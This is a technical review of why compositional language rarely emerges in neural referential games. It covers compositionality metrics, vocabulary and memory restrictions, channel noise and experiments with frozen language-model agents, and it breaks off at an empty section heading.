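# Compositional language in referential games: why it often fails to emerge, and what changes when speaker and listener see different things

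## The referential game and how compositionality is measured

Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop when a task requires them to share information. The standard experiment is the referential game, a cooperative game in which a speaker sends a message about a target and a listener must identify that target. Since about 2017 the players have mostly been neural networks, and the symbols they exchange have no meaning when training starts. The networks usually learn to win nearly every round, but they develop a compositional language much less often. In a compositional language, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged, as the meaning of "red circle" follows from "red" and "circle".

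Researchers have tried to get players who succeed at the game to develop compositional languages by changing the objects, the rules or the population of players, and sometimes by giving speaker and listener different views of the same target. How well these changes work depends a good deal on how compositionality is measured, and the common measures agree less than one might expect.

### Lewis's signalling game

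The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention without anybody first agreeing on them in words. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a sexton in a belfry knows whether the redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere, who must warn people, does not know. The sexton can hang zero, one or two lanterns. If he hangs one for land and two for sea, and Revere acts accordingly, neither has any reason to change. The convention is stable but arbitrary, since two for land and one for sea would have worked just as well. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, treat this game as the common template for models of communication in fields from philosophy to robotics.

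Some stable outcomes are uninformative. Suppose the sexton hangs no lantern whatever he sees, and Revere always does what would be best if he had no information. Neither can do better by changing only his own strategy. Game theorists call this pooling, or partial pooling if only some of the states share a signal.

Each lantern signal stands for a whole situation, so the signals can't be compositional. Compositionality is possible only when the things being described have several properties and the messages have several symbols.

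### The neural version

*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical version of the game. In each round, a program draws a target and four distractors (the wrong items) from a pool of objects. The speaker sees only the target and encodes it as a vector of numbers. It then feeds the vector to a recurrent network, which produces a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network picks symbols from a fixed alphabet until it emits a stop symbol or reaches the maximum length. The listener reads the message with its own recurrent network, encodes each of the five candidates, and points to the one whose vector best matches the message. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise. They share no weights and get no other feedback.

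In a discrimination game, the listener uses the speaker's message to pick the target from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, the listener sees no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message, typically by naming the value of each attribute. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) points out that a discrimination game becomes a reconstruction game as the candidate set grows to include every possible object.

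Agents can score highly with a crude code when there are few candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues used everyday concepts such as cats and sofas, each with a list of attributes. When messages could have at most two symbols, the agents used only 31 different messages for 363 concepts, almost twelve concepts per message on average, and still picked the right candidate 92 per cent of the time. This partial pooling works because four random distractors seldom include another concept with the same message. When messages could have up to ten symbols, the agents used 355 different messages and accuracy rose to 98.5 per cent. The difficulty also depends on the choice of distractors, since a goat is harder to pick out among sheep and cows than among bikes and eggplants.

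### Training through discrete symbols

The message makes training difficult because its symbols are discrete. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, making many small changes to their weights in whatever direction reduces the error. But a small change to the speaker's weights either leaves the chosen symbol the same or swaps it for another, so no gradient can pass from the listener's error back through the message to the speaker.

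REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, avoids this problem by trial and error. The speaker samples its symbols from probabilities that its network computes, and after a win the algorithm makes the symbols just sent more probable. The speaker's weights move along R · ∇ log p(m | x), where R is the reward, m the message and x what the speaker saw. The resulting estimates are noisy, so experimenters subtract the average reward from R, which also makes a message less probable after a loss. They add a bonus for variety to keep the speaker from settling on particular messages too early.

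With Gumbel-Softmax, the speaker instead adds random noise to its score for each symbol during training and sends a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, usually dominated by one symbol. The blend varies smoothly with the weights, so the listener's error can pass directly back to the speaker. At test time the speaker sends ordinary single symbols. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, consider this the more stable but less realistic method, because the agents learn as though their brains were connected. A common compromise is to train the speaker with REINFORCE and the listener with ordinary gradients.

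Both methods optimise only for reward, and in one picture-choosing game arbitrary messages can provably earn the full reward. Newer experiments with large language models keep the game but change the learning method. Anand and colleagues keep both models' weights fixed and use an optimiser to rewrite each model's written instructions based on its wins and losses.

### Two codes for four objects

Take a world of four objects and messages of two symbols from the alphabet {a, b}. There are exactly as many messages as objects.

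| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle (RC) | aa | aa |
| Red square (RS) | ab | bb |
| Blue circle (BC) | ba | ab |
| Blue square (BS) | bb | ba |

Code A is compositional because its first symbol gives the colour and its second gives the shape. Code B also gives every object its own message, so agents who have learned it win every round too. But the meaning of its second symbol depends on the first. A final b means blue after an initial a, but red after an initial b. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) use the term "naïve compositionality" for cases where symbols denote parts of the input independently of one another and so recombine freely, as they do in Code A but not in Code B.

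In a holistic code, each message stands for a whole item and its parts carry no meaning of their own. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, use the term more broadly for any unambiguous code that is not compositional, which includes Code B. Under the stricter definition, Code B is a mixed case, because its first symbol marks shape. In a world this small, every unambiguous code that is not compositional is mixed in this way. Of the 24 ways to match four objects to four messages one to one, 8 are compositional, and in each of the other 16, one of the two positions tracks a single attribute.

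Eight out of 24 makes compositional codes look common. They become rare very quickly. With two attributes of three values each there are nine objects, and two-symbol messages over a three-letter alphabet give nine messages. The number of unambiguous codes is

9! = 362,880.

To build a compositional one, an experimenter decides which attribute comes first (2 ways), then assigns the three letters to the values of one attribute (3! = 6 ways) and to those of the other (6 ways), which gives

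2 × 6 × 6 = 72,

or one code in 5,040. With eight values per attribute and eight letters, the same calculation gives about one in 4 × 10⁷⁹.

Compositional codes are even rarer when there are more messages than objects. If the speaker in the four-object world had three letters to choose from, the share of winning codes that are compositional would fall from one in three to one in 42. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) suggests this imbalance as one reason why agents with more messages than objects do not find compositional codes. It can only be part of the explanation, because gradient descent does not pick codes at random, and a network may learn some kinds much more easily than others. But if training had no preference among winning codes, a compositional one would be very unlikely in any world of reasonable size.

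### Topographic similarity

Lazaridou and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no formal definition of compositionality that would settle how to measure it. Researchers instead use several proxies, the most popular of which is topographic similarity, the correlation between the distances between items and the distances between the messages that describe them. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced it to the study of language evolution in 2006. *From Signals to Structure* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents, uses it as the main indicator of compositional structure, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes it as widely used.

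The distance between two objects with attributes is normally the number of attributes on which they differ. The distance between two messages is their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. With four objects, there are six pairs to compare.

| Pair | Object distance | Message distance, Code A | Message distance, Code B |
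|---|---|---|---|
| RC–RS | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RC–BC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RC–BS | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| RS–BC | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| RS–BS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BC–BS | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For Code A, the two columns of distances are identical, so the correlation is 1. For Code B, each column has a mean of 4/3. The products of the paired deviations from the mean add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −2/3 ÷ 4/3 = −0.5. The usual version correlates ranks, which gives the same result here because each column holds only two distinct values. Ren and colleagues print 0.5 for a holistic code of the same type, apparently because they dropped the minus sign.

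A high score therefore means that similar objects get similar messages. This is a weaker property than compositionality, and a compositional code doesn't always score high. Anand and colleagues used objects of four letters and gave each letter its own block of three binary symbols. This code is compositional by design, but its topographic similarity was only about 0.5. Changing one letter always changes the object by one step but can change anywhere from one to three symbols in the message, so distances between messages don't consistently track distances between objects. They propose dividing an emergent code's score by the score of a perfect code on the same objects, and never comparing raw scores across games. Published scores are often reported without this baseline.

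### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed two stricter measures. Positional disentanglement is high when each position in the message carries information about one attribute only. For each position one computes the mutual information between the symbol there and every attribute, that is, how many bits the symbol reveals about the attribute. The score is the gap between the best and the second-best attribute as a share of the symbol's own entropy (its total variability in bits), averaged over positions:

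posdis = average over positions j of [ I(sⱼ ; best attribute) − I(sⱼ ; second-best attribute) ] ÷ H(sⱼ)

The score averages only over positions where the symbol varies. In Code A, the first symbol carries one bit about colour and none about shape, and the second does the reverse, so the score is 1. In Code B, the first symbol carries one bit about shape, but the second carries no information about either attribute considered separately, so the score is 0.5.

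Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula, but with the count of each symbol in the message in place of the symbol at each position. It suits languages in which order doesn't affect meaning, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". Code A scores 0 because b means blue in one position and square in the other, so the number of b's gives as much information about colour as about shape. Code B, oddly, scores higher, at 0.33.

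The table also includes a code that mentions only colour, as well as three miniature languages that Chaabouni and colleagues built by hand to bring out the differences. Each language has two attributes with four values each and uses three-symbol messages.

| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
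| Colour only (red = aa, blue = bb) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed order, one attribute spelled with two symbols | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Mostly fixed order | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Free order, a separate symbol for each value | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

The colour-only code does not distinguish circles from squares, yet it gets the maximum score on both disentanglement measures and scores higher than Code B on topographic similarity. With a single random distractor, a speaker and listener using it would also succeed in five rounds out of six. A disentanglement score is therefore meaningful only alongside a demanding test of whether the listener can identify every object.

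*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) observes that positional disentanglement also depends on a fixed order. The free-order language in the last row therefore scores badly on it. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) cites a stricter reading, in which the measure assumes exactly one position per attribute. But under the formula, an attribute can occupy several positions without penalty, as long as no position encodes two attributes.

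These measures also fail to capture some rules. In the harder game used by Anand and colleagues, each object had three letters drawn from six possible letters, and each message had only eight binary symbols, one too few to give each letter its own block. One code that works treats the object as a number in base six and writes that number in binary. The object with digits 3, 5, 4 becomes 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110. This rule covers all 216 objects, including any the agents have never seen, so the messages are not arbitrary names, but no symbol belongs to any one letter. Even when executed perfectly, the code scores only 0.329 on positional disentanglement and 0.183 on topographic similarity, which would normally lead a reader to conclude that it had little structure.

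Across all successful runs in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.38 with the bag-of-symbols measure and only 0.08 with positional disentanglement. It seems safer to treat the three as measures of different properties.

### Zero-shot accuracy

The other approach tests what agents can do with a code. Zero-shot accuracy measures how often they succeed on combinations of familiar attributes that the experimenter withheld from training. For instance, the agents might train on blue triangles and red circles, then see a blue circle for the first time in the test. The speaker must then compose a message it has never sent, and the listener must interpret it.

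Suppose the blue square is missing from training in the four-object world. A listener who has learned the other three messages of Code A knows that an initial b means blue and a final b means square, so it can read bb correctly the first time it sees it. In Code B the missing message is ba. The listener has seen an initial b only with a square and a final a only with a red object, so reading symbol by symbol wrongly gives "red square".

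The test separates the two codes here if we assume that the listener reads symbol by symbol. Real networks may find some other regularity, like the base-six rule, and pass even though their messages have no separable parts. Failure is also ambiguous, because three training examples are very few, and networks could fail on the fourth object even if they had used Code A for the first three.

Accuracy on unseen objects depends heavily on which objects the experimenter withholds from training. With messages of up to ten symbols, the agents of Lazaridou and colleagues identified 81.6 per cent of unseen ordinary concepts. For objects with randomly combined attributes, such as a square, red, furry, metallic thing, they managed 42.6 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. A listener in a discrimination game can also score well above chance with little knowledge of the code. Anand and colleagues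 simulated a listener that used only one fact about the four-letter code, that repeated letters produce repeated blocks. It picked the target from eight candidates 58.9 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for chance.

All of these measures also depend on the experimenter's list of attributes. If the list contains only colour and shape, reliably conveying relative position does not raise a code's score. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only the juxtaposition of independent symbols, whereas natural languages also have constructions that apply one meaning to another.

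### How the two agents' inputs can relate

In the games so far, the speaker and listener receive the same representation of the target, but they can also receive different ones. Input variation means any difference between what the speaker and the listener observe of the target, and it comes in several kinds. The table draws partly on the classification of referential games in *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020).

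| Relation | What the agents receive | What a message can no longer safely rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Identical input | The same photograph of a cat | Nothing is ruled out, down to the brightness of one pixel |
| Altered copy | The photograph, and a cropped, shifted or recoloured version of it | Details that the alteration changes |
| Different instance of the same kind | Photographs of two different cats | Anything peculiar to one cat |
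| Partial against full view | Part of a scene or some of its attributes, and the whole | Whatever lies outside the smaller view |
| Different viewpoint or sense | The object from the front and from the side, or a picture and a written description | Position in the frame, visible outline, or anything only one sense reveals |

Denamganaï and Walker use "partial observability" to mean that the speaker sees the target but not the distractors. This affects what the speaker needs to say, because a speaker who knows that all the other candidates are blue can just say "red". This differs from the setup in the fourth row, where the agents have different views of the target.

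When Denamganaï and Walker drew up their classification, they could name only one earlier study that gave agents different viewpoints. They expected such games to be considerably harder, because the agents have to overcome a difference in perception as well as agree on a code. Different viewpoints are especially interesting for spatial language. A small camera shift moves a cup within the frame but leaves it to the left of the plate, while from the far side of the table the cup appears to the right of the plate.

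Giving agents different views does not necessarily drive them towards compositional messages. Suppose each of the four shapes from the earlier example appears at a random place in the picture, and the speaker and the listener see it in different places. Messages about place now fail, so the agents have to talk about colour and shape. Agents using either Code A or Code B do this and win every round. If differences in input do favour one code over the other, the effect must come through something besides the reward for a correct choice, such as which code the networks find easier to learn.

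## A question-and-answer game won without compositional language

Code A and Code B earn the same reward, so something other than reward must determine which kind of code agents settle on. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Their agents learned to win every training round in three versions of one game, but they developed a compositional language only in the last and most restrictive version.

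### The game

Each object has a colour, a shape and a style (such as dotted or solid), with four possible values for each, which makes 64 objects. Both agents speak and listen, so I call them the questioner and the answerer. The answerer sees the object. The questioner sees only a task, which is one of six ordered pairs of attributes, such as (colour, shape). In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the object's values for the two attributes in the task. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise. The agents are recurrent networks trained with REINFORCE on 80 per cent of the objects.

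| Setting | Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Training objects | Unseen objects, both values right | Unseen objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized vocabulary | 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| Vocabulary matched to attributes and values | 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| Minimal vocabulary, no memory | 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

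A questioner guessing at random would get both values right 6 per cent of the time and at least one right 44 per cent of the time. The test is small, with 78 cases (13 withheld objects on six tasks each), and the scores for getting both values right correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers.

### Two ways to win without compositionality

With 64 answer symbols and two replies, the answerer had 4,096 possible sequences for 64 objects. It mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to name the object. Symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The questioner learned this codebook and read off whichever two values its task required. This holistic code reduces the conversation to Lewis's one-way signalling game. The agents did badly on objects they had never seen because they had no agreed names for them.

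Compositional language also failed to emerge in the second setting, although the questioner had three symbols for the three attributes and the answerer had twelve for the twelve values. The answerer did not need the order of the attributes in the task, and three attributes form only three unordered pairs. The questioner therefore used its first symbol to identify the whole pair, and its second carried no consistent information. The answerer then had to convey one of 16 combinations of values, with 12 × 12 = 144 two-symbol sequences available. It assigned sequences to combinations more or less arbitrarily. Its second reply meant nothing without the first, and the same symbol stood for different values in different tasks.

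Kottur and colleagues attribute the poor score on unseen objects to the lack of compositionality. That is probably only part of the explanation. A withheld object was new only in its combination of all three attributes, and almost any two of its values should have occurred together in some training object. A code for pairs of values could therefore have worked for unseen objects if the answerer had ignored the third attribute. The answerer's replies seem to have depended on all three.

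In the third setting, each question symbol stood for one attribute and each reply for one value of it. When the object was a red square and the task was (shape, colour), the questioner sent Y for shape and received 2 for square, then sent X for colour and received 4 for red. The reply 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y, in any round. Even with this language, the agents failed on about a quarter of the unseen cases, mostly because the answerer gave a wrong reply to the right question. Accuracy on new objects is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a language is compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues later found networks that generalised well without compositional messages.

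### Why removing the memory worked

In the third setting, Kottur and colleagues cut the answer vocabulary from twelve symbols to four and reset the answerer's internal state between rounds. The smaller vocabulary alone would not have ruled out an arbitrary code, because four symbols over two rounds still give 16 sequences, exactly enough to number the 16 combinations in any order. But to use such a numbering, the answerer's second reply must depend on which pair of attributes the first question named. The reset prevents this, because the reply can then depend only on the object and the current question.

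Together the two restrictions force a compositional code, at least if the questioner always asks the same two questions for a given task. In the colour–shape task, the two replies have only 16 possible sequences to distinguish 16 combinations, so they cannot also convey style. A task that involves style therefore needs a different pair of questions. Three question symbols form three pairs, one for each pair of attributes, so each symbol must be used in two tasks. A symbol used in both the colour–shape and colour–style tasks can only draw replies about colour, the one attribute those tasks share.

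In the third setting, the agents used compositional language because every other way of winning on all 64 objects had been removed by the experimenters, not because the agents had come to prefer it. If there had been more answer symbols than values, they would again have had some room for other strategies, even without memory.

### Limits on vocabulary and model size

Other experiments suggest that a tight channel, one with few possible messages, produces compositional codes only under particular conditions.

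In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. An agent might have the private goal of getting another agent to go to the red landmark, and had to communicate this with a stream of symbols. Each agent saw the world from its own randomly rotated orientation, so none could usefully refer to the "left-most" landmark.

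When Mordatch and Abbeel limited the vocabulary to fewer than 20 symbols, training got stuck on codes that confused different concepts. They instead allowed 20 symbols and penalized rare ones. Each use of a symbol added roughly the logarithm of that symbol's share of all utterances to the reward. Using a symbol that made up half of all utterances lowered the reward by 0.7, while using one that made up a hundredth lowered it by 4.6. Common symbols became more common, and synonyms disappeared. The agents used many symbols early in training and then settled on a smaller set, with separate symbols for actions, landmarks and other agents.

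In new test rounds, the agents' reward was −0.39 with communication and −0.92 without it, so the symbols were useful. The evidence that they were compositional comes from inspecting conversations, not from a score such as topographic similarity. Mordatch and Abbeel also credit the variety of tasks. In rounds with a single landmark, the agents only had to convey the action, and they could reuse the symbol for it in more complicated rounds, so it is hard to say how much the penalty contributed by itself.

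In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) varied message length and network size separately. Their reconstruction game had a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values, and messages of 19 to 25 binary symbols. An efficient code needs at least 20 symbols, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A compositional code needs 24, because it encodes the six attributes separately and each requires four binary symbols to distinguish ten values.

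To measure compositionality, they divided the positions in the message among the attributes and calculated how much uncertainty about each attribute remained after reading only the positions assigned to it. The lowest value across all possible divisions is the residual entropy, which ranges from 0 for a fully compositional code to 1. They trained each combination of message length and network size ten times, using networks with about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters (adjustable weights).

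No network solved the task with 20 symbols or fewer. Larger networks could solve it with fewer than 24, but only with codes that were not fully compositional. With 24 symbols, all but the smallest networks could learn a perfectly compositional code. Tightening the channel therefore ruled out compositional codes in this game, whereas it helped to rule out non-compositional ones in the game of Kottur and colleagues. The effects differ because the four values in Kottur's game fit a four-symbol alphabet exactly, while encoding ten values in Resnick's game takes four binary symbols and leaves six of their 16 patterns unused. As a result, the compositional code for Resnick's game needs a channel with almost 17 times as many messages as objects.

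Resnick and colleagues suspected that the size of the network mattered more than the channel. A compositional code should take fewer parameters than a holistic one because it needs an entry only for each value, not for every object. They saw the restrictions in Kottur's game as special cases of limited capacity. Their results support this idea for small networks, since those that succeeded did so only when the channel had room for a compositional code. They also expected networks above some size to memorise objects instead of learning the structure, but found no such limit. One run with 971,400 parameters got every training object right and every validation object wrong, but most large networks generalised. Either the networks were still too small to memorise so many objects, or this architecture makes compositional codes more likely for some other reason.

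### Noise in the channel

Noise offers a different kind of pressure. It makes some codes fail more gracefully than others without reducing the number of possible messages.

Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, began by proving that agents cannot discover from evenly distributed data alone which attributes to encode. In Code B, for example, the first symbol gives the shape, and the second separates red circles and blue squares from the other two objects. If we counted this odd grouping as an attribute in place of colour, Code B would be compositional and Code A would not. All four objects appear equally often, so their frequencies don't show which grouping is natural, and something about the networks or the scoring has to favour colour.

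Noise can create this preference if the scoring gives partial credit. Suppose each symbol has a 10 per cent chance of changing in transmission. In Code A, each changed symbol makes exactly one attribute wrong, so the listener gets an average of 0.2 attributes wrong per message. In Code B, changing the first symbol of aa (red circle) gives ba (blue square), which makes both attributes wrong. The average for Code B is 0.28. If only completely correct answers counted, the two codes would score the same, because both fail whenever any symbol changes, which happens 19 per cent of the time.

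Kuciński and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Among codes that give every object its own message, the compositional ones are exactly the ones that minimise the expected penalty. This holds if the penalty grows with the number of wrong attributes and noise does not make the symbols useless. The proof also assumes one symbol per attribute, exactly as many letters as values, and a listener that already knows the code.

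Their experiments relaxed some of these assumptions. The speaker saw pictures of objects in four shapes and four colours and sent two symbols from a five-letter alphabet, which gave 25 possible messages for 16 combinations. Over 100 training runs per noise level, average topographic similarity was 0.79 without noise, rose to 0.87 at a noise level of 0.1, and declined at higher levels. Accuracy fell as noise increased. A random one-to-one code would score below 0.2 on average, so most of the structure was present even without noise.

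That structure seems to come largely from the listener, which had separate outputs for colour and shape, each with its own error signal. When Kuciński and colleagues shuffled the colour–shape combinations and trained the two outputs on the resulting abstract labels, the agents' code became compositional with respect to those labels, not colour and shape.

A tighter channel did not help here either. With exactly 16 messages, training was less stable and moderate noise had no clear benefit. With 64 messages, topographic similarity reached 0.88, but only at a noise level of 0.24. The agents also generalised poorly to withheld combinations until they had briefly trained on them. Selecting only the accurate runs makes the results look better, but this can be misleading at high noise, where few runs qualify. In *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, 80 of 100 runs exceeded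 85 per cent accuracy at a noise level of 0.1, but only four did at 0.3.

Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that noise might favour error-correcting codes in a more general setting. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) found something close to this in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*. Their agents used ten-symbol messages to tell photographs apart, and noise hid symbols at random. The reward depended only on picking the right picture, with no partial credit, and the messages were long enough to repeat information.

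The agents trained with noise learned to send redundant messages. When each symbol had a one-half probability of being hidden, agents trained at that noise level picked the target from 4,096 candidates 68 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for agents trained without noise. Both groups reached 97 per cent when no symbols were hidden. The redundancy makes the messages robust, but robust messages can still be holistic. Vital and colleagues point out that Kuciński's method adds noise to the speaker's continuous outputs before sampling a symbol, which makes learning easier.

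### Lookup tables in frozen language models

Large language models already know words for colours and shapes and can state a rule explicitly, so they might avoid the problem. *From Signals to Structure* tested this with one model, gpt-5.4-mini, as both speaker and listener. The model's weights were frozen, so it could adapt only through its prompt. The eight objects combined two colours, two shapes and two sizes, and the listener chose among four candidates. Both agents saw their last 20 rounds, including the correct answers. Some agents also had a longer-lasting memory, such as a private notebook of up to 150 words.

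After 200 rounds, most pairs had developed something like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each message. Agents that shared a public table of successful messages were right 83 per cent of the time in the last 50 rounds, but their topographic similarity was very close to zero. Agents with private notebooks did best with 25 possible messages, at 87 per cent, and their topographic similarity averaged only 0.10. In one run, the speaker recorded separate symbols for red, blue, circle, square and small in its notebook, but the listener kept a list of whole messages. The pair still reached 88 per cent because the listener could use the candidates to resolve many ambiguities.

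The smallest channel that could give every object its own message was among the worst performers. Its three binary symbols gave eight messages for eight objects, and each symbol could encode one of the objects' three two-valued attributes, much as in Kottur's third setting. Yet accuracy averaged 54 per cent over eight runs, with or without a notebook. If the speaker gave two objects the same message early on, it could only repair the mistake with the one message left unused, and the agents rarely agreed on that message.

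Less memory did not produce a good compositional code either. With 25 messages, agents without notebooks had a higher topographic similarity (0.38) but a lower accuracy (75 per cent), and more than half of the objects shared their usual message with another object. These are averages of three runs, which varied widely. Agents without notebooks also lack a different kind of memory from Kottur's answerer. The answerer lost the previous round of a conversation but kept the language in its weights, whereas a frozen model without a notebook loses any convention that drops out of its recent history.

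Anand and colleagues obtained compositional codes from frozen models in a larger world. Their easier game had 4,096 objects and 4,096 messages, and each agent saw only 19 past rounds, far too few to build a lookup table. After the optimiser rewrote both agents' instructions, the speaker used a code with a separate block for each letter. Even without access to past rounds, the listener identified 91 per cent of unseen objects, far above the 59 per cent it could have reached by spotting repeated letters alone.

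The number of objects may explain much of the contrast, since eight entries fit easily in a notebook. But both agents also had initial instructions to state a reusable rule, and the speaker was instructed to keep to its rule unless its record of past rounds contradicted it. These instructions favour systematic codes. Anand and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the structure came from the models' earlier training.

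In Anand and colleagues' harder game, where separate blocks for each letter do not fit, the listener identified only 11 per cent of unseen objects with the same method, against 5 per cent for guessing. They then penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the listener's memory for longer, and optimised the speaker first. One run in ten arrived at a fully shared base-six code when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions, and all four runs did when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them. When the researchers gave the listener the speaker's rule, it chose correctly 97 per cent of the time, so the hard part was working out the rule from the messages.

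## Objects with many attributes: generalisation without compositional messages

Kottur and colleagues tested their agents in a world of 64 objects, which is small enough to memorise. When Chaabouni and colleagues tested agents in larger worlds, the agents did generalise, but mostly without compositional messages. One might have expected compositional messages there, because agents who can't memorise every object have to generalise, and a code that generalises ought to be compositional. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that researchers regard compositionality as a precondition for generalising at scale.

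Chaabouni and colleagues used a reconstruction game in which each object is a list of two to four attributes, and each attribute has 4 to 100 possible values. The smallest world had 25 objects and the largest had 10,000. The speaker received each value as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single one), so no value resembled any other. The agents trained on 90 per cent of the objects, and the remaining 10 per cent combined familiar values in new ways. The researchers ran most settings ten times and kept only the runs that exceeded 99.9 per cent accuracy in training.

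### Variety in the training objects

Accuracy on unseen objects rose with the size of the world (rank correlation 0.86). In a world of two attributes with ten values each, the agents got every unseen object wrong, even with smaller networks. With 100 values per attribute, they got nearly all of them right. It made no difference whether a world was large because it had many attributes or because it had many values.

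Larger worlds also provide more training examples, so Chaabouni and colleagues checked whether that explained the result. They drew 10,000 training objects from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute. Accuracy on unseen objects fell from 92.7 to 66.7 to 22.8 per cent as each value of one attribute occurred with fewer values of the other (on average 100, 71 and 50). Agents apparently need to see a value in many combinations before they can handle it in new ones. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports a similar condition for neural networks in general, which generalise across combinations as data and model size grow, provided the training examples cover enough of the possible tasks.

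Agents in large worlds also needed more available messages than there were objects. In worlds of 10,000 objects, no run succeeded with exactly 10,000 messages, although a compositional code would have fitted. Resnick and colleagues similarly found that tight channels caused trouble.

### Accurate codes with low scores

Chaabouni and colleagues then compared accuracy on unseen objects with topographic similarity and the two disentanglement measures. Accuracy correlated significantly with at least one of these measures in only 4 of 141 settings. Seven of the 423 correlations were significant at the 1 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about four. This is weaker evidence against a link than it sounds, because with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level.

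The spread of compositionality scores is more convincing. In one setting, with two 100-valued attributes and three-symbol messages, the codes that exceeded 98 per cent accuracy on unseen objects had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72, topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64, and bag-of-symbols disentanglement from 0.03 to 0.4.

Two of these codes were more than 99 per cent accurate on unseen objects, but one scored 0.70 on positional disentanglement and the other 0.05. To see what these scores reflect, the researchers shuffled the symbols at one position across all the messages and recorded how often the listener still got each attribute right.

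| Position shuffled | Score 0.70: first attribute | Score 0.70: second attribute | Score 0.05: first attribute | Score 0.05: second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Second | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

In the higher-scoring code, the third symbol mostly gives the first attribute and the second symbol mostly gives the second attribute. But the speaker uses only 98 and 96 different symbols in these positions for 100 values, so some symbols are ambiguous, and the first symbol shows which value is meant. Chaabouni and colleagues call this "leaky disentanglement". In the lower-scoring code, shuffling any one position makes the listener wrong about both attributes most of the time, so the listener needs all three symbols to work out either value.

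High scores on one measure, positional disentanglement, did predict good generalisation. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on it, 90 per cent exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on unseen objects. The share was 50 per cent for the bag-of-symbols measure and only 11 per cent for topographic similarity.

These results undercut the idea that a need to generalise is enough to produce compositional language. Entangled codes, in which the meaning of each symbol depends on the others, can also work for new objects, so a process that favours agents who generalise could just as well keep an entangled code as a compositional one. The experiment did not directly favour such agents, since it did not reward success on unseen objects.

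### What new listeners find easy

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that compositional codes had a different advantage in being easier for new listeners to learn. They took speakers whose codes already generalised well in 100-by-100 worlds, froze the speakers and trained new listeners from scratch. For listeners built like the original, positional disentanglement correlated with learning speed at 0.87 and with accuracy on unseen objects at 0.80. For listeners with a tenth as many hidden units, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.55. For feed-forward listeners, which take in the whole message at once, they were 0.35 and 0.50.

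The correlations were positive for most other channels too, but they nearly disappeared with twelve-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 50. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) cites related evidence that both small recurrent networks and the large language model GPT-3 learn languages better when they are more structured. Regularity matters more for a new listener, which has to learn a finished code, than for the original listener, which could adapt to the speaker's peculiarities while both were still learning.

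### The advantage depends on the task

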